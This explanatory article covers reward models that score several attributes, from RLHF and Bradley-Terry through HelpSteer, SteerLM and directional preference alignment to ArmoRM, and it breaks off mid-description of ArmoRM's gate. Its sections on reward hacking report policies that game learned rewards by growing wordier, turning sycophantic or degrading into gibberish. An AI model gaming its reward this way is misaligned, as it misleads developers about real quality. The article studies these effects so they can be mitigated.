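# Reward models that score several human preferences at once: attribute heads, mixtures of experts and how far their trade-offs can be inspected

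## What a reward model is, and what a single score hides

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. The score should match how people would judge the answer. Developers use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and to pick the best of a language model's answers to a prompt. Most reward models output one number. Some newer designs output a separate score for each quality, such as correctness or verbosity, and then combine the scores.

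Developers need reward models because they often cannot write down what makes an answer good. They can write a rule that checks a sum or a short program, but nobody has a rule for a clear explanation of inflation or a tactful letter. For these, developers ask people which answers they prefer and fit a model to the replies. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) discusses both rules and trained reward models as sources of reward, along with language models prompted to act as judges.

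### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first trained GPT-3 on answers that contractors had written, so that it followed instructions reasonably well, and then took three more steps.

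Developers first collect comparisons. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair records which answer the contractor preferred, but not why. Developers ask for comparisons because people are inconsistent when they score answers with numbers, as the textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

The second step is to train the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues took a language model with 6 billion parameters, removed the final layer, which predicts the next word, and trained the model to output a single number instead. The large model is called the backbone, and the small output layer on top of it is called the head.

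The third step uses the reward model to train a language model, called the policy. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

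A developer can also leave the policy unchanged and use the reward model for best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n answers and keeping the one with the highest score.

### From a choice to a number

Comparisons are choices and a reward is a number, so RLHF needs a rule that connects them. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. For a prompt $x$ and two answers $A$ and $B$ with scores $r(x,A)$ and $r(x,B)$, the chance that a person prefers $A$ is

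$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose $A$ scores 2.0 and $B$ scores 1.0. The difference is 1, so the probability that a person prefers $A$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. A difference of 2 would give 88%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training uses the formula to fit the scores to recorded choices. The loss for each choice is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, which is small when the chosen answer has the higher score. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chose $A$ and 1.31 if they chose $B$. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss over all recorded choices.

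Only the difference between two scores affects the predicted percentage. Scores of 102.0 and 101.0 would give the same 73%, so a score has no natural zero, and Ouyang and colleagues had to shift theirs until the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The percentages can be quite accurate. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic checked predicted choices against actual ones, using comparisons kept out of training, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The predictions were very close for a reward model trained on helpfulness data alone, and slightly under-confident for one trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together.

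The model predicts the choices of particular raters, though, and raters disagree. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

### One score, two explanations

Suppose someone asks in which year the Berlin Wall fell. Answer A gives 1989 and adds two accurate sentences of history. Answer B is just "1991". A rater chooses A, and after training the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.0. Two quite different reward models could have produced those scores. One responds only to correctness and the other only to length:

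| Answer | Correct | Long | Score if only correctness counts | Score if only length counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1989, with two sentences of history | yes | yes | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| B: "1991" | no | no | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| C: "1989" | yes | no | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| D: 1991, with two sentences of history | no | yes | 1.0 | 2.0 |

For A and B, both models give a 73% chance that a person prefers A and have the same loss, so nobody can tell them apart from the rater's choice or the scores. They differ on C and D, where the length model scores the wrong answer higher. Training on many pairs like C and D would separate the two explanations, but they remain hard to separate in a dataset where the longer answer is usually also the better one.

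OpenAI did collect some of the missing information. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors note whether an answer made up facts, ignored the instruction or gave harmful advice. The researchers used those notes to evaluate the finished models, but trained the reward model only on the rankings.

Bai and colleagues report a case where the ambiguity mattered. A user asks how the US presidential election works. One answer admits to not knowing and suggests a Google search. The other explains the Electoral College fluently but gets the figures wrong, giving the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. Their reward models scored the inaccurate answer far higher. The higher score may reflect the answer's length, its confident tone, or the fact that most of the explanation was usable, which might have led a reasonable rater to choose it too. People wrote both answers, but the training data contained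 only answers written by models, so the example may also have been too unfamiliar for the score to mean much.

### Reward hacking, and the case of length

Not knowing why an answer scored well becomes a problem once a policy is trained to raise that score. The policy may learn to score higher without getting better by the standard the score stands for, which is called reward hacking. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says this happens because the learned reward is a stand-in for what people value, and training selects whatever answers score highest on it.

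In 2020, OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reports that as OpenAI optimised the models more strongly against a single reward model, their summaries improved and then got worse. One over-trained model summarised a man's question about taking up gymnastics at 28 with near-gibberish that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees".

Length caused a milder problem in the same project. Raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies came to write summaries as long as the set-up allowed. When the researchers controlled for length, the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the model's summary to the human-written one dropped from 70% to 65%, so length explained a minority of the model's advantage.

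Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found that length accounted for a much larger share of the reward gain on other data. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions and answers, RLHF raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The figure was 27% on general dialogues and 53% on technical questions. They also trained policies with a reward based only on closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, these policies beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for policies trained with the real reward model. Language models judged those comparisons and may favour length themselves, so the 2% figure is the stronger evidence.

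Simply subtracting length from the score would penalise detail that people often want, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out, and that some prompts request. Corrections for length can also go too far. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had a language model pad correct answers to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. All five reward models they tested showed a length bias. The oldest scored the padded answers higher. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity, scored padded answers so low that short wrong answers sometimes ranked above long correct ones.

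Biases also tend to increase together. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit either length or sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with the user) also came to show more of the other. A developer who sees only a single score rising can't directly tell which of the two is raising it.

### The first separations

Developers began to split the score because helping the user can conflict with avoiding harm. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected a separate dataset for each goal. In one, crowdworkers asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. A reward model trained mainly on either dataset did much worse than chance on the other, which makes sense, since a flat refusal is harmless but useless. Training on a mixture of the two fixed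 most of this, but the resulting model still gave a single score.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes two reward models for Meta's language model of the same name, one for helpfulness and one for safety. On Meta's helpfulness comparisons, the helpfulness model picked the better answer 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety comparisons, the safety model led by much less, 64.5% to 62.8%, so the case for separate models was stronger for helpfulness than for safety.

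Meta used a hand-written rule to get a single reward for training. The reward was the safety score $R_s$ if the prompt was tagged as risky or if $R_s$ was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score $R_h$ otherwise. An answer to an untagged prompt with $R_s = 0.10$ and $R_h = 0.90$ therefore received 0.10, while the same answer with $R_s = 0.20$ received 0.90. On Meta's test set, 89% of the answers below the threshold were unsafe, so there were few false alarms, but only 55% of the unsafe answers fell below it.

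Anyone can read this rule and tell which score applied to a given answer. But the rule never trades one score off against the other, and "helpfulness" is still a single number that combines correctness, length and tone.

### Mixtures of experts

The designs that followed mostly replace the handwritten switch with a learned one, and the idea for that is much older than language models. In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*, described a system of several small networks, the experts, together with a gating network that sets how much each expert counts for a given input. The gate produces one raw value $x_i$ per expert, and the softmax function turns these values into weights:

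$$p_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The weights are always positive and add up to one. For example, if a reward model has three experts and the gate's raw values are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If the experts then score an answer at 1.0, 3.0 and −1.0, the weighted sum is 0.665 + 0.735 − 0.090 = 1.31.

The gate doesn't need all the input that the experts receive. Jacobs and Jordan's *A competitive modular connectionist architecture* reports a test on a vision task in which the experts received an image and a label for the task (name the object, or locate it), while the gate received only the label. Similarly, in many reward models the experts receive the prompt and the answer, while the gate receives only the prompt.

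The way a mixture of experts is trained affects whether each expert's output means anything on its own. Jacobs and colleagues compared two ways of measuring error. The first compares the target with the blended output of all the experts. If the target is 10 and two equally weighted experts output 0 and 20, the blend is exactly right and the error is zero, even though each expert is off by 10. The second measures each expert's squared error separately and then averages them, which gives 100 in this example. Experts trained on the first measure learn to cancel one another's mistakes, while those trained on the second compete, and each tends to take over the cases it handles best.

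In a test on recordings of four vowels from 75 speakers, a network trained with a refined version of the competitive measure divided the vowels between its experts. Training took about half as many passes through the data as an ordinary network needed, with the same 90% accuracy on new speakers. In every run with four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with a weight of practically zero, so a system can use far fewer experts than it has.

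Many large language models contain layers also called mixtures of experts. In these layers, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks, so the model can have more parameters without using all of them on every token. The sub-networks pass lists of numbers to the next layer rather than scoring answers, and no one has assigned them qualities such as correctness. A reward model whose backbone contains these layers can therefore still output a single unexplained score.

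### How RewardBench counts

Developers usually compare reward models on the benchmark *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024). Each item holds a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as a win if the better answer gets the higher score. Accuracy is the percentage of wins, and random scores would give 50%.

The main set has 2,985 prompts in four sections: Chat, Chat Hard (where the worse answer often looks good but answers a different question), Safety, and Reasoning, which pairs correct code or mathematics with faulty versions. A fifth section, drawn from older preference datasets, has half the weight of each of the others because its labels are noisy. The open single-score model FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 scored 99.4, 65.1, 87.8 and 86.4 on the four main sections and 74.9 on the older data. Its total is (338.7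 + 37.45) / 4.5, or 83.6, which doesn't show that it scored 34.3 points lower on Chat Hard than on Chat.

RewardBench counts a win the same way whether the scores are 2.0 and 1.0 or 2.0 and 1.99, and whatever feature of the answer produced them. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (2025), is harder. In all but one subset, the reward model has to find the one correct answer among four, so random scores reach only 25%. The remaining subset, Ties, has prompts with several correct answers, and it also tests whether the score gaps between correct and incorrect answers are larger than those among the correct ones. A high rank does not rule out length bias, since the reward model that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard when Fein and colleagues ran their tests was one of the five in which they found it.

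## HelpSteer: rating five attributes and adding them with fixed weights

OpenAI did not use its contractors' notes on each answer to train its reward models. Nvidia used similar notes as training data in a series of datasets called HelpSteer. Raters score each answer on five attributes, a reward model learns to predict the five scores, and adding the predicted scores with fixed weights gives one number. Nvidia used this method in 2023 and 2024, then went back to comparisons between answers.

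### Who rated the answers, and on what scale

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, worried that a reward model trained on bare choices would learn to prefer length. They had about 200 raters in the United States score 37,120 answers to some 10,000 prompts. One of Nvidia's own language models had written the answers, up to four for each prompt. The raters first took a training course, which ended with a test on 35 sample answers. They then scored every answer from 0 to 4 on each attribute:

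| Attribute | What raters judged | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses what the user wanted | Fully in the spirit of the request |
| Correctness | Whether it is accurate and covers everything the prompt asked for | Entirely wrong, or no attempt at the task | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing |
| Coherence | Whether it is clear and consistent | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear |
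| Complexity | How advanced the language is | A child could follow it | An expert could have written it |
| Verbosity | How long and detailed it is, given the prompt | As short as possible | Lengthy, wordy or full of detail |

Complexity and verbosity differ from the other three attributes because a high score is not necessarily good. Under the guidelines, verbosity is judged relative to the detail the prompt calls for, so two answers of the same length can get different scores. Correctness includes completeness, so a very short answer can lose correctness marks for what it leaves out.

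In one example from the guidelines, the task is to summarize a passage about blue light and eye damage in two sentences. An answer that just copies the passage's first sentence gets 0 for helpfulness, 1 for correctness and 4 for coherence, while a comparison with a better answer would have recorded only that it lost.

### How far the raters agreed

Only one person rated each answer in the first HelpSteer, so its data could not show how consistent the raters were. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used about 1,000 raters. At least three people rated each answer, and two more did so if the first three disagreed strongly about helpfulness. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

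The table reports agreement as a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The weighting counts a four-point disagreement sixteen times as much as a one-point disagreement. The table also gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in the two datasets.

| Attribute | Agreement at first | After improvements | After final filtering | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
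|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1 | 1 |
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Clearer guidelines account for some of the improvement in agreement, and the rest comes from discarding ratings that disagreed. Nvidia kept only the three ratings closest to one another for each answer, and its contractor removed raters who often disagreed with the others. Nvidia then dropped about 10% of the samples because the raters still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This filtering removed roughly half of all ratings, so agreement among a fresh group of raters would probably be lower than the final figures.

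Agreement on coherence and complexity stayed low. For coherence, one likely reason is that the average answer scored 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little variation for raters to agree about. The reward model learns these two attributes from noisier ratings than it gets for helpfulness and correctness.

Helpfulness and correctness ratings are nearly interchangeable in HelpSteer2. Their correlation is 0.943, so either one accounts for about 89% of the variance in the other. The same person gives both ratings, so their overall impression of the answer may influence both. Verbosity has almost no correlation with helpfulness, which is unusual for a preference dataset. These ratings therefore give a reward model little basis for associating length with quality.

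### Fitting five scores by regression

Nvidia built its HelpSteer2 reward models on two backbones, Meta's Llama 3 70B and its own Nemotron-4 340B. Each has five heads, which read the backbone's representation of the last token of the answer and output one number per attribute. Training minimises the squared difference between these outputs and the raters' scores. For $N$ answers, with $\hat r_k(x_n,y_n)$ as the prediction for attribute $k$ and $r_{n,k}$ as the average human rating, the loss is, up to a constant factor,

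$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\big(\hat r_k(x_n,y_n)-r_{n,k}\big)^2$$

Suppose raters gave an answer 4, 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the model predicts 3.5, 4, 4, 0.5 and 1. The loss for that answer is 0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25 + 1, or 1.5.

The model predicts scores on the same scale the raters used. A predicted helpfulness of 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt, so a developer can discard all training examples that score below some threshold. Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed scale. For example, a Bradley-Terry model Nvidia trained later gave RewardBench answers scores between −33.5 and 2.7.

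Wang and colleagues argue that predicting verbosity separately helps the model distinguish length from quality, but their results don't isolate that effect. Their Llama 3 70B reward model scored 88.8 on the four main sections of RewardBench after training on HelpSteer2, but only 66.1 after training on the first HelpSteer, which has the same five attributes. The same base model scored 73.9 after training on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Data quality evidently mattered more than splitting the score into attributes.

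### From five scores to one

RewardBench needs a single score for each answer, so Nvidia used a weighted sum of the five attribute scores. For the 70B model, the weights were 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness, 0.45 for coherence, 0.55 for complexity and −0.4 for verbosity. Because verbosity has a negative weight, the wordier of two answers with otherwise equal scores ranks lower.

The HelpSteer2 guidelines contain an example that shows the sum at work. The prompt gives a short paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One answer is "No". The other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph." With the guidelines' ratings in place of the model's predictions, the scores are:

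| Attribute | Weight | "No": rating | "No": contribution | Full sentence: rating | Full sentence: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 4 | 2.60 | 3 | 1.95 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 4 | 3.20 | 4 | 3.20 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | 0 | 0.00 | 2 | −0.80 |
| Total | | | 7.60 | | 6.70 |

The short answer scores 0.90 higher overall. It gains 0.65 from helpfulness and 0.80 from brevity, and loses 0.55 because its language is simpler.

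The weights are weaker evidence of what people value than they seem. Nvidia chose them by searching for the values that scored best on RewardBench, then reported RewardBench scores using them. Tuning five numbers on 2,985 prompts can't overfit by much, but it still inflates the scores slightly. Helpfulness and correctness also rise and fall together, so moving weight from one to the other changes few rankings. The 340B model weights correctness at 0.74 and helpfulness at apparently only 0.3 (the paper misprints the number), yet it scored higher, at 92.0.

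The positive weight on complexity is harder to defend. Raising complexity from 0 to 4 adds 2.2 points, more than an answer loses when its helpfulness drops by three. That may suit the prompts in RewardBench, but it works poorly when a ten-year-old asks what gravity is. An answer that is too hard for the child should get a lower helpfulness rating, but that rating would have to fall a long way to cancel the complexity bonus. Later designs such as ArmoRM add a gate that adjusts the weights for each prompt.

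Nvidia dropped both of these weights when it trained policies, and used only 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence. After PPO, the policy's answers were slightly shorter, averaging 1,497 characters instead of 1,514. Most results changed very little, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 60% to 56% even though correctness had the largest weight. Wang and colleagues suspect this happened because the training prompts contained too few multiple-choice questions, the format TruthfulQA uses.

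### SteerLM: asking the policy for particular scores

A developer can also use attribute scores without adding them up. Dong, Wang and colleagues objected in *SteerLM* (2023) that RLHF builds in values that users cannot change afterwards. Their method trains the policy to write responses that match given attribute scores, so users can request the scores they want.

First, developers train a model to predict attribute scores from human ratings. They use it to label a large set of existing conversations. Then they train the policy to reproduce each answer $y$ given the prompt $x$ and the answer's scores $a$, by maximising $\log P(y \mid x, a)$. The training data includes both bad answers with low scores and good answers with high ones. When the policy is used, someone writes the desired scores into the prompt, for example 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence and 2 for complexity and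 verbosity. The original recipe ended by training the policy on its own best answers, but Nvidia left this step out for HelpSteer because it added little.

A 70-billion-parameter SteerLM model trained with HelpSteer's ratings scored 7.54 out of 10 on MT Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions whose answers GPT-4 grades. An RLHF model built on the same base model scored 7.21 and took nearly five times as much computing. But the two models were trained on different human data, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

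The control over length worked well. As Wang and colleagues turned verbosity up, the average answer grew from 422 to 1,125 characters. The control over complexity had much less effect, raising the reading level only from US grade 8.5 to 9.1.

They also removed the attributes one at a time, and concluded that each one improves the quality it is named after. Their results show that the scores affect the policy, but only partly support that conclusion. Without the correctness scores, TruthfulQA accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.7%, but without the verbosity scores it fell further, to 52.2%. Text coherence, measured by how well another language model could predict the answers, also suffered most when they removed verbosity.

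Nothing in this training checks that an answer really has the scores the user asked for. Nvidia tried to fix that in HelpSteer2 with a version called SteerLM 2.0, which starts from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)$$

The right side multiplies the chance that an ordinary language model writes answer $y$ by the chance, according to the reward model, that $y$ has scores $a$. The policy writes ten answers to each prompt, and training moves it towards those with a high product. Two rounds raised the MT Bench score from 8.17 to 8.28 but left Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user questions, almost unchanged (39.3 before, 39.1 after). Researchers still use the original idea as a baseline. For example, *Steerable by Design* (November 2026) includes its own SteerLM-style version, which puts a list of attributes and levels in front of each question.

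### Directional Preference Alignment: letting the user set the weights

A SteerLM user can request a combination of attribute scores that no answer can achieve. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, give the example of a summary of *Romeo and Juliet* with the highest helpfulness and the lowest verbosity. Such a summary may not exist, in which case the policy's behaviour is unpredictable. Their method, Directional Preference Alignment, has the user specify a trade-off instead of target scores, so there is always a best available answer.

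The user gives two numbers, $v_1$ for helpfulness and $v_2$ for verbosity, with $v_1^2 + v_2^2 = 1$, so that only their proportion matters. The reward is

$$R = v_1 \, r_{\text{help}} + v_2 \, r_{\text{verb}}$$

Suppose one answer scores 80 for helpfulness and 70 for verbosity, and a shorter one scores 70 and 40. A user who cares only about helpfulness sets the weights to (1, 0), and the first answer wins by 80 to 70. Another user sets them to (0.8, −0.6), which gives the first answer 64 − 42 = 22 and the second 56 − 24 = 32, so the shorter answer wins.

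To train the policy, the researchers drew five such pairs of numbers for each prompt, had the policy write 16 answers for each pair, and kept the answer with the highest $R$. They then trained the policy on the answers they kept, with the two numbers written into its instructions, and ran the procedure four times. They never gave verbosity a positive weight, because answers that score higher on helpfulness tend to be longer anyway.

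On prompts held back from training, the resulting model's answers scored as more helpful at any given verbosity than those of SteerLM or a standard model trained on comparisons, but the scores came from the same reward model that had picked the training answers. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers, the model still beat SteerLM but only roughly matched the standard model. The evidence is therefore stronger for control over the trade-off than for a gain in quality. That control covers only two attributes and depends on users knowing which numbers they want.

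### UltraFeedback: ratings from GPT-4

The reward model in that experiment also learned from UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues released in 2023. It has 64,000 prompts, about six times as many as HelpSteer, with four answers each. GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and also gave an overall score. UltraFeedback has no verbosity score, so Wang, Lin and colleagues took that one from HelpSteer.

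Nvidia avoided GPT-4's ratings. In 2023 its researchers objected that nobody had checked them against human ratings, and that OpenAI's terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) add that GPT-4 favours its own answers and those of models trained to resemble it. They also argue that GPT-4's accuracy, 86.0% on RewardBench, limits the quality of any dataset it labels. However, ArmoRM trained with GPT-4-generated data and scored 90.8%, so the limit is not strict.

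GPT-4 labelled the better answer in some of RewardBench's Chat Hard items. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) compares its best reward model with Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. The two models scored within 2.2 points of each other on items labelled by people, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on items labelled by GPT-4. Training on GPT-4's ratings seems to make a reward model favour the same answers as GPT-4, which raises its measured accuracy on the items GPT-4 labelled.

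### Back to a single score

While collecting HelpSteer2, Nvidia had also asked raters which of the two answers they preferred, how strongly, and why. That allowed Wang and colleagues to train reward models on ratings and on comparisons of the same answers, all with Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the backbone:

| Training | RewardBench, four main sections |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five attributes, with a weighted sum | 92.4 |
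| Regression on helpfulness alone | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, with stronger preferences counting for more | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness regression first, then the same Bradley-Terry training | 93.7 |
| The same, with the second stage's changes to the model extrapolated | 94.1 |

The third row uses the usual Bradley-Terry loss multiplied by 1, 2 or 3, depending on whether raters called the chosen answer slightly better, better or much better. The model in the last row had the top score on the leaderboard in October 2024, and Nvidia released it as Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward.

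The four extra attributes did not improve accuracy overall, though the five-attribute model scored slightly higher on Chat Hard (85.5 against 84.2). The differences were small, and Wang and colleagues preferred helpfulness alone mainly because it is simpler, with no conflicts between attributes and no weights to choose. Comparisons also added information that the ratings had missed. Raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores.

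The same researchers acknowledge that Nvidia gave up some transparency in exchange. They describe regression models as somewhat interpretable, because the scores can show that an answer is, say, wordy but simple, and Bradley-Terry models as not interpretable. When they trained a policy on the new reward model with the REINFORCE algorithm, the policy's Arena Hard score rose from 55.7 to 85.0 and its answers grew from about 1,730 to 2,200 characters. A benchmark that corrects for length also showed a large gain, so the extra text was not just padding, but the reward alone does not show how much of the gain came from length.

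HelpSteer3-Preference, from 2025, contains 40,476 pairwise comparisons of answers and no attribute ratings. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries compared answers to general, scientific, coding and multilingual prompts, and gave a one- or two-sentence reason for each choice. Nvidia used the comparisons to train two single-score reward models, one on the English-language data and one on the multilingual data. The best results were 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot small errors despite differences in style, and 73.7% on JudgeBench, which tests judgements of correctness. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward had scored 70.7% and 66.9% on the same tests.

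The English model had a clear length bias. It picked a short correct answer over a short wrong one 84.6% of the time, but over a long wrong one only 59.8%. The multilingual model's drop was much smaller, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Both models output a single score, so the difference must come from their training data, and a single-score model can evidently be fairly robust to length. But finding the bias required a benchmark with matched short and long answers.

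Wang and colleagues also trained generative reward models, which write a critique of an answer before scoring it. These reached 84.2% on RM-Bench and 75.1% on JudgeBench, and averaging 32 scores raised the best results to 85.5% and 78.6%. A person can read the critique, but the score need not follow from the reasons in it. Each judgement took more than 100 times as much computing as a Bradley-Terry score, so the researchers considered these models much less practical for RLHF. By December 2025, however, Nvidia was using one for RLHF. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model trained on HelpSteer3, users' votes from a public chatbot comparison site and synthetic safety data. Nvidia chose it because several studies had found that such models handle unfamiliar answers better than Bradley-Terry models do, which lowers the risk of reward hacking.

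## ArmoRM: nineteen attribute scores and a gate that weighs them

Nvidia's weights were the same for every prompt, so complex language earned the same bonus whether the question came from a physicist or a ten-year-old. ArmoRM, a reward model from 2024, also predicts attribute scores and adds them up, but a small network picks the weights after reading the prompt. The name stands for Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, describe how they built it. (Haoxiang Wang, the first author, also led the work on Directional Preference Alignment. The HelpSteer papers are by a different Wang.)

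The researchers wanted developers to see why an answer scored well and to correct the reward model if the reason was bad. Suppose 40% of an answer's score came from its helpfulness and 60% from its length. A developer who saw this split would know the model had rewarded length more than helpfulness, and could change the weights so that only helpfulness counted.

ArmoRM's developers also thought that pairwise comparisons waste information. UltraFeedback contains a rating for every answer, but people usually convert the ratings into pairs before training. A pair of answers rated 1 and 5 then looks the same as a pair rated 2 and 3. ArmoRM learns from the ratings themselves.

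They argue that the weights should change with the prompt because people care about different things in different situations. Safety should count heavily when a prompt could easily draw out a dangerous answer, but it hardly matters when someone wants help with a math problem, where helpfulness should decide.

Training has two stages. First, 19 heads learn to predict ratings. Then the gate learns how much weight to give each head for a given prompt.

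### Nineteen attributes from eight datasets

No single dataset had all the ratings the researchers wanted, so they combined eight:

| Dataset | Examples | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | Helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | Overall score, instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | Whether the answer is safe |
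| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | Code complexity, style, explanation, instruction-following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | "Prometheus score" |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | Overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | "Judge LM" |
| Argilla-Math-Preference | 2,400 | None of its own (adds to UltraFeedback's instruction-following) |

The datasets use different scales, so the researchers converted every rating to a number between 0 and 1. For example, a HelpSteer rating of 3 out of 4 becomes 0.7. BeaverTails records only whether an answer is safe, so safe answers get 1 and unsafe answers get 0.

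Some attributes are near-duplicates. Helpfulness appears twice, and HelpSteer's correctness is much like UltraFeedback's truthfulness. Wang and colleagues kept them separate because people graded HelpSteer and GPT-4 graded UltraFeedback, under different guidelines. This avoids mixing two standards in one head, but it makes the weights harder to interpret. A developer who wants to know how much helpfulness counts has to check two weights, and arguably those for overall score and overall quality as well. Names such as "Prometheus score" identify the dataset a grade came from but give little information about what was good in the answer. Coverage is also uneven, with five attributes for code and only one for safety.

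### Fitting the heads

ArmoRM's backbone comes from FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the single-score Bradley-Terry model that scored 83.6 on RewardBench. The same research group had trained that model from Meta's Llama 3 8B. For ArmoRM, they replaced its output layer with 19 linear heads.

Given a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the backbone produces a list of numbers $f_\theta(x \oplus y)$ at the last token of the answer. Here $\theta$ stands for the backbone's parameters and $x \oplus y$ for the prompt followed by the answer. The list has 4,096 numbers, according to the configuration file from RLHFlow, the group's open-source project. Each head multiplies these numbers by its own set of 4,096 weights and adds up the results. If $w$ holds the weights of all the heads and $r$ holds the ratings, the training objective is

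$$\min_{\theta,\,w}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,y,r}\,\big\lVert w^\top f_\theta(x \oplus y) - r \big\rVert_2^2$$

Nvidia used the same squared error for HelpSteer2. The formula also allows for training the backbone, but for ArmoRM the researchers froze $\theta$ and fitted only $w$.

No example has all 19 ratings, so the loss skips the missing ones. If the model predicts 0.7 for the safety of a BeaverTails answer that raters marked safe, the loss for that answer is $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$, whatever the other 18 heads output.

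Because the backbone is frozen, the heads don't affect one another, and the first stage amounts to 19 separate linear regressions. It also takes little compute. The researchers ran the backbone over the data, saved its outputs and fitted the heads on a CPU. The 19 heads have 77,824 parameters in total, in a model of about 7.5 billion.

This low-compute approach has drawbacks. Each head learns only from examples that carry its rating, but it scores every answer. The code-readability head, for instance, learned from answers to programming questions but also gives poems a readability score, and the first stage doesn't check whether such scores mean anything. The heads can also use only information that a weighted sum can extract from the backbone, which was last trained to predict overall preference, not these attributes.

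### A gate that reads the prompt

The gate takes the backbone's output at the last token of the prompt, $f_\theta(x)$, and produces one weight for each attribute. The weights are never negative and always add up to one:

$$g_\phi(f_\theta(x)) = (g_1,\dots,g_{19}), \qquad g_i \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i = 1$$

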